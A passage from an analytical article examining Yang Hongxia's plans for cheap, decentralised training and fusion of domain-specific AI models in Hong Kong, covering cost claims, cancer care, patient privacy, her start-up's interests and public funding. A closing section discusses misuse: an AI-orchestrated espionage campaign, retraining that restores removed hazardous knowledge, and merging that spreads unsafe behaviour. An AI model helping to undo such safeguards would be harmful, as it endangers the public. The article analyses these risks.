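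FP4 might supply some of that, but in October 2025 PolyU said the team had only begun work on it. Fusion saves money only if the alternative is to train one large model covering every participant's field, and it doesn't reduce the cost of a hospital's own training. A simpler technique in *InfiMed-Foundation* is more promising. Zhu and colleagues represented each image with 144 tokens instead of 729 during pre-training, then restored the full detail for fine-tuning. This could save far more than FP8 if the data is mostly scans.

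The "less than half" claim is hard to assess because PolyU does not define the conventional method it uses for comparison. If that method is training the same model on the same data in BF16, the published measurements do not show a saving that large. If it is training a large model from scratch, almost any use of an open-weight model costs less than half as much, with or without Yang's techniques.

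### Cancer care

Cancer is the team's main medical application. In early 2025, Yang was working on a cancer model with hospitals in Zhejiang and Beijing. By October, PolyU had named four partners: Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou, Shandong Cancer Hospital, and Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Hong Kong. Yang told PolyU's magazine, "If we can tackle cancer, other medical problems will not be too difficult."

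One intended use is radiotherapy. Before treatment, a doctor marks on the patient's scans which tissue the beam should hit, which is slow. PolyU expects Yang's model to find these target areas and save two-thirds of the doctor's time on a case, but it gave no trial or measurement to support this forecast. Its announcements describe joint development with the hospitals, not routine use on patients.

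The published InfiMed results do not show whether the model can do this job. They come from public datasets, not the partner hospitals' records, and in nearly all the tests the model answers in words or chooses between options. A model may correctly identify a tumour in the left lung on a scan and still draw its edge a centimetre out. For radiotherapy, the relevant measures are how closely the model's outlines match those of specialists and how long doctors spend correcting them.

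PolyU has also overstated the results it does have. It cited *InfiMed* for the claim that the team's medical models "outperform all peer models" on diagnosis and reasoning "across all key areas". In an earlier version of that paper, fine-tuning raised the score on questions about tissue images from 64.5% to 85.4%. But on the medical part of MMMU, the fine-tuned model scored 55.3%, below the 56.7% scored by the same-sized general model the team had started from.

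None of these experiments tests Yang's first premise, that private records contain something valuable that a general model lacks, because Doll and colleagues used web pages and Zhu and colleagues used public medical data. The premise is plausible, and the partner hospitals are well placed to test it by training one model with their records and one without, then comparing the two on new patients.

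### What a shared model can reveal

At the conference in July 2026, Yang described hospitals that train models on local clinical data and then fuse models from departments such as oncology and cardiology, while keeping the data private. Keeping records on site prevents the most obvious leak, which is sending files to another institution, but the trained model still leaves the hospital with traces of those records in its parameters.

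Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that appear in it repeatedly. Someone with access to a model can also test whether a particular record was in its training data, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. If the model was trained on cancer patients' records, confirming that a person's record was included would disclose their diagnosis. Removing names helps, but a rare tumour, an age and a home district may be enough to identify someone. If a patient later asks the hospital to delete a record, the hospital can remove it from a searchable archive at once, but would have to retrain the model without the record to be sure of removing its influence.

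Hospitals can reduce these risks with differential privacy, in which the training software limits how much any single record can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. This mathematically guarantees a limit on how much the model can reveal about any one record. But it usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, which are among the best reasons to use a hospital's own data.

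The fusion method also affects how much a hospital reveals. Merging models directly requires someone to have every hospital's parameters. InfiFusion needs only each model's ten highest scores at every position in a set of answers. A hospital could keep its model, compute those scores itself for an agreed list of public questions, and send only the scores. That would reveal much less, but still something. PolyU promises that decentralisation will protect patients' privacy, but the only protection it describes is that the data stays local.

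### What InfiX.ai sells

Yang's start-up, InfiX.ai, sells tools to organisations that train their own models, so she gains financially if more organisations do so. Investors valued the company at US$250 million in 2025. InfiX.ai developed its main product, InfiCube, with hardware partners. It is a machine for training and running models on a customer's premises. According to PolyU's *Startup Founded by Prof. Yang Hongxia* (2026), InfiCube controls who may use it and records what they do. Those features protect the machine and its files, but do not stop a model from memorising its training data.

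A 2025 investor brief published by the FII Institute, a Saudi organisation that runs an investment conference, claims more for InfiX.ai than the research supports. It says every company, whatever its size, "requires" an InfiX.ai model, and puts the market at US$100 trillion, nearly the world's annual economic output. The brief lists Aramco, the Chinese battery maker CATL and Baidu's venture fund among the investors, and says the company is seeking more than US$80 million. It also says the company's work with four cancer hospitals achieved performance "close to GPT5", but the team's published medical models trailed GPT-5 by 11 to 14 points on the image tests and by nine on HealthBench-Hard.

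Yang's own, more moderate forecast is that smaller companies in particular will have domain-specific models within five years. The price of computing will not prevent this, but many of these companies have too little text for continual pre-training. A firm with 10,000 documents of 1,000 words each has ten million words, about one five-hundredth of the amount Doll and colleagues used to gain six points. It would probably do better to fine-tune an open-weight model on a few thousand examples of its own work and let the model search the documents. If that counts as having a domain-specific model, Yang's forecast may well come true, but the firm would not need the continual pre-training that InfiX.ai offers.

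## What she proposes for Hong Kong and developing countries

Yang's plan for Hong Kong, which PolyU published in 2025, relies on public computing centres, where hospitals and small firms could use machines instead of buying their own. It names Cyberport and the Science Park, the city's two government-backed technology parks, and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou on the mainland. Each would train small domain-specific models on whatever processors it has, including entry-level ones, and Yang's team would then fuse the models.

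Yang mostly presents Hong Kong as well placed for AI. She told PolyU that her method "positions Hong Kong to lead in GenAI development" and would also help China's chip industry. According to an October 2026 Headline Daily headline on PolyU's list of press coverage, she described the city as being in a "黃金窗口期" (golden window). She could instead have presented Hong Kong as shut out of AI, since American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to both the city and the mainland. In July 2024, the month she joined PolyU, OpenAI also began blocking software connections from places it does not serve, including Hong Kong.

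### Using mixed and Chinese processors

An ordinary large training run keeps all its GPUs in step, so slow ones hold back the rest. If half of them run at half speed and all get equal shares of the work, the fast ones sit idle half the time. Under Yang's plan, a slow processor delays only the model it is training. The finished model is a file of numbers that any brand of chip can read, so her team could fuse a model trained on Huawei's processors with one trained on Nvidia's. Chinese chips could then do useful work without having to run in step with Nvidia's, which depend on different software.

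Memory limits the size of model that entry-level processors can train. Training with the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages used in later corrections. A model with one billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes, one with four billion needs 64, and one with 14 billion needs 224, before counting intermediate results. A cheap GPU with 24 gigabytes could train only the smallest of these, unless engineers linked several GPUs together or trained only part of the model.

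The team's published results don't yet show that the plan works on such hardware. Both InfiR, its one-billion-parameter model, and InfiFusion ran on high-end Nvidia H800 chips. However, a centre for Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors opened at the university in August 2025, according to PolyU's press list. A good test would be to train the same small model on Ascend and on Nvidia chips, fuse each version with the same set of other models, and publish the scores and the hours each took.

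### How much computing power Hong Kong has

*Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development*, a June 2026 paper from Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, put the city's total computing power at 5,000 petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. Cyberport's supercomputing centre, which opened in 2024, has 3,000 petaflops, or 60% of the total. Cyberport's *AI Ecosystem and Empowerment in Industries* describes the centre and its neighbouring AI laboratory as a platform that mixes different kinds of processor, so in that respect it already suits Yang's plan.

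An H800 can do roughly one petaflop in a 16-bit format and two in an 8-bit one. The bureau does not specify a format, so Cyberport's figure could mean about 3,000 such GPUs or about 1,500. Either number is enough to pre-train a large model from scratch. At PolyU's estimate of one to two million GPU hours, this would take between two weeks and two months if one project used the whole centre. The Hong Kong government could therefore pay for an open base model, which a single university department could not afford, though other users of the centre would have to wait.

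Competing with the leading laboratories would be harder. The government is building a much larger site at Sandy Ridge, near the mainland border, which it expects to supply 180,000 petaflops by 2032, or 36 times the city's present capacity. The total investment will be at least HK$23.8 billion (about US$3 billion), according to METROHK's *孫東：全面釋放AI潛力* (2026). The planned capacity is equivalent to up to 180,000 H800 GPUs, slightly fewer GPUs than Elon Musk's xAI was already running in Memphis in 2025. In *Hong Kong's AI push needs a broader vision and more realistic goals*, the politician Regina Ip (2026) accepts that the city is unlikely to outspend Silicon Valley or outscale Shenzhen, and argues that it does not need to. Yang's plan fits that view, since it requires many modest training runs and no record-breaking ones.

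### Who receives the subsidised computing

Since October 2024 the government has run a three-year, HK$3 billion Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme, which mainly helps universities, research institutes and companies pay for time at Cyberport. By the end of May 2026, 31 projects had signed agreements. Universities lead 14 of them, companies eight, government bodies seven and research institutes two. PolyU has five, more than any other university. The companies range from start-ups to the telephone operator HKT, and the government bodies include the police and the Monetary Authority. No hospital is listed in its own name, although several university projects are medical.

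The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau put the approved subsidies at nearly HK$1.4 billion, an average of about HK$45 million (US$5.8 million) per project. Two million GPU hours would cost less than that, US$4 million at the rental price assumed earlier, though Cyberport may charge more. The bureau does not give amounts for individual projects, but if the average is typical, some recipients could have afforded to pre-train their own model.

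The government plans to spend HK$300 million on helping small companies buy off-the-shelf AI and cybersecurity products, whereas Yang wants them to build models. The government may have judged the companies' needs better, because a company that has not yet found a use for an existing model will gain little from training a new one. Industry representatives at a Hong Kong trade fair in April 2026 worried that too few of the city's businesses used AI at all (The Young Reporter, *InnoEX 2026*, 2026).

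### Her grants and public posts

Yang has benefited from this system more than most. Her university page lists HK$62.6 million for Co-GenAI. According to PolyU (2025), HK$41.79 million of this comes from the Research Grants Council, Hong Kong's main public funder of academic research, and the rest comes from PolyU and the other participating universities. The page also lists HK$35.4 million for the first stage and HK$60 million for the second stage of a project on AI infrastructure for companies, under RAISe+, a government scheme that helps universities commercialise research. With a research grant of HK$1.1 million, the total is about HK$159 million (US$20 million).

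The subsidy scheme pays 90% of the computing costs of Yang's cancer model at Cyberport. A second project on the government's list is a Co-GenAI platform from her start-up, InfiX(HK).ai. Her page also lists hardware donated by Nvidia and US$200,000 for the start-up from a Google programme. Yang is campaigning for researchers without resources, but she has resources herself, and her team's results at Cyberport may not be possible for a group that has to pay the full price.

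In March 2026 the government appointed Yang to the board of the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute until March 2028, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Government announces appointments to Board of Directors* (2026). The government owns the institute and has given it HK$1 billion. The institute is to fund university research, match AI products with industries that need them, and advise the government on regulation and computing infrastructure. Yang also sits on the Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy, which Financial Secretary Paul Chan chairs. She is one of its 15 members from outside government, not counting the heads of public bodies who sit on it because of their posts.

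The committee discussed computing infrastructure, data security and governance at its first meeting on 29 June. The Hong Kong Government's *Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy holds first meeting* (2026) quotes only Chan, and there is no public record of what Yang advised there or on the institute's board. The posts give her a chance to argue for shared computing, but they also create a possible conflict of interest, because she could be advising on money and infrastructure that her laboratory and company might use. Boards normally handle this by having members declare their interests and leave the room. Her main grants date from 2025, before either appointment.

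### Sovereign AI for developing countries

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Yang extended the argument to countries. According to PolyU, she said her approach would let developing countries train "sovereign AI models" locally and affordably, keep control of their data, and narrow the gap with richer countries. She said they could also connect their models with those of other countries without exchanging data. PolyU did not name a country or a price. In Guangzhou that September, according to ifeng, she told the audience not to think of sovereign AI as remote, because it concerned every individual too. She also has a commercial interest here, since the *InfiX.ai Investor Briefing* (2025) lists government among the company's markets.

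In November 2024 the Indonesian telephone operator Indosat and the technology company GoTo released Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for Indonesian and two of the country's regional languages, Javanese and Sundanese. They made one of these models much as Yang recommends, so it is a practical test of her approach. Google had pre-trained the base model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, had continued the pre-training on South-East Asian languages. The Indonesian team then trained the result on another 50 billion tokens.

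According to the model's documentation, this last step used 32 Nvidia H100s for seven days, or 5,376 GPU hours, which would cost about $11,000 at two dollars an hour. Salaries, data collection and failed attempts would add a good deal, but a developing country can clearly afford it, so Yang is right about the cost of adapting a model. However, the developers needed neither InfiFusion nor her team's FP8 tools. They saved money by starting with a model that Google had already paid to train.

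Building permanent capacity costs far more. In 2024 Nvidia and Indosat planned a US$200 million AI centre in Surakarta, nearly 20,000 times the cost of that training run. A country can avoid the expense by renting GPUs abroad, but then its data has to leave the country, which sovereign AI is supposed to prevent.

Sahabat-AI also still depends on foreign companies. The chips are American, the base model is Google's, and Google's terms for Gemma 2 prohibit certain uses. Even Indosat belonged mostly to a joint venture between a Qatari company and a Hong Kong one when it released the model. Indonesia gained a copy that it can run at home, retrain on its own data and keep using if Google stops releasing models, but it did not gain the ability to make the next base model.

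That may be enough independence for most purposes as long as several suppliers compete. AI Singapore built its earliest models from scratch, then moved to bases from Meta and Google, and in late 2025 released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. It still needed somebody else's model, but it didn't depend on any single company. India has gone further. Its government gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100s, and in 2026 Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. India still needed Nvidia's chips, and few developing countries have its budget or as many engineers.

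### What she asks of governments

Yang has said more about technology than about law. Her clearest proposals are that computing centres should pool their mixed hardware and that organisations should keep control of their own data. Her team also intends to release its FP8 training software for anyone to use, according to The Standard's *PolyU develops new GenAI training method that halves computing time*. PolyU's summary of her January 2026 interview with Croucher News has only one sentence on regulation, in which she favours "smart regulation" that promotes responsible use "without stifling technology". Almost any technology company would agree with that, and it leaves open whether developers should have to test a model before releasing it and who should pay when a fused model does harm.

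Yang's argument also implies measures that she has not publicly proposed. Someone has to reserve time on shared machines for small organisations to train models, or large universities and telephone companies will take most of it. If the scheme depends on open-weight models, governments that want it to last should protect the right to publish them and perhaps pay for a base model themselves. If data is to stay local while models move between Hong Kong and Zhejiang, regulators need to decide whether a model trained on patients' records counts as personal data when it crosses the border.

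### Misuse and oversight

Open models and cheap training tools are also available to criminals, and a company cannot supervise a model that runs on someone else's computer. In "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model.

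Closed services do not prevent all misuse, however. Those attackers had already broken into some of their targets when Anthropic stopped them, and others could get around a ban by buying access through someone else's account. Attackers also do not need to train a model if they can download a capable open one, so the open-weight models Yang builds on pose more danger than the training she wants to spread.

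Her methods raise two problems. One is that continual pre-training can restore knowledge that a developer deliberately left out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's pre-training data. The model then resisted as many as 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. Yang's team used about 5 billion medical tokens for its small model, and wants to make runs of that size routine. An attacker would still have to find the dangerous texts, and can already do such training with existing software, but cheaper and simpler tools would make it easier.

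Fusion can also spread faults. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that common merging methods could pass one model's unsafe behaviour on to the merged model unless developers included safety examples in the process. A network of hundreds of contributors would therefore need someone to check every model before accepting it and test the combined model afterwards. Regulators can inspect a handful of large laboratories far more easily than thousands of small ones.

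Yang, however, emphasises the danger of a few companies owning the only capable models. Those companies could raise prices, collect their customers' data or cut off an entire territory, as OpenAI did with Hong Kong. A government with power over them could do the same. An organisation with its own copy of a reasonably good model is much less exposed to these risks.

Which danger is greater depends on how capable the widely available models are. A four-billion-parameter model that reads cancer scans is of little use to a hacker, and the case for letting hospitals build one is strong. But Yang also hopes that fusing hundreds of models will produce artificial general intelligence. The safety objection is strongest against this aim, because if she were right, everyone who took part in the network would have a system as powerful as the leading laboratories', and no one could withdraw it.

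Yang does not appear to have addressed the risk of someone retraining an open model to do harm. In their September 2026 article, she and Chao conceded that closed models make safety easier to manage, then turned to the power this gives their owners. Her remark to Croucher News that "the final decision-maker is still the doctor" deals with mistakes in a hospital, where everyone means well, and her privacy promises protect the people in the data. Neither would prevent deliberate misuse of an open model.

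Her proposal for Hong Kong offers part of an answer, because the operators of a shared computing centre know who is training models on its machines. Cyberport already signs an agreement with every project it subsidises. It could require safety tests before a team releases a powerful model, and refuse computing time to teams that will not run them. The city's AI guidelines are advisory, and a government working group is still reviewing which laws need to change. The tests would also cover only models trained at the centre, and only before their release.
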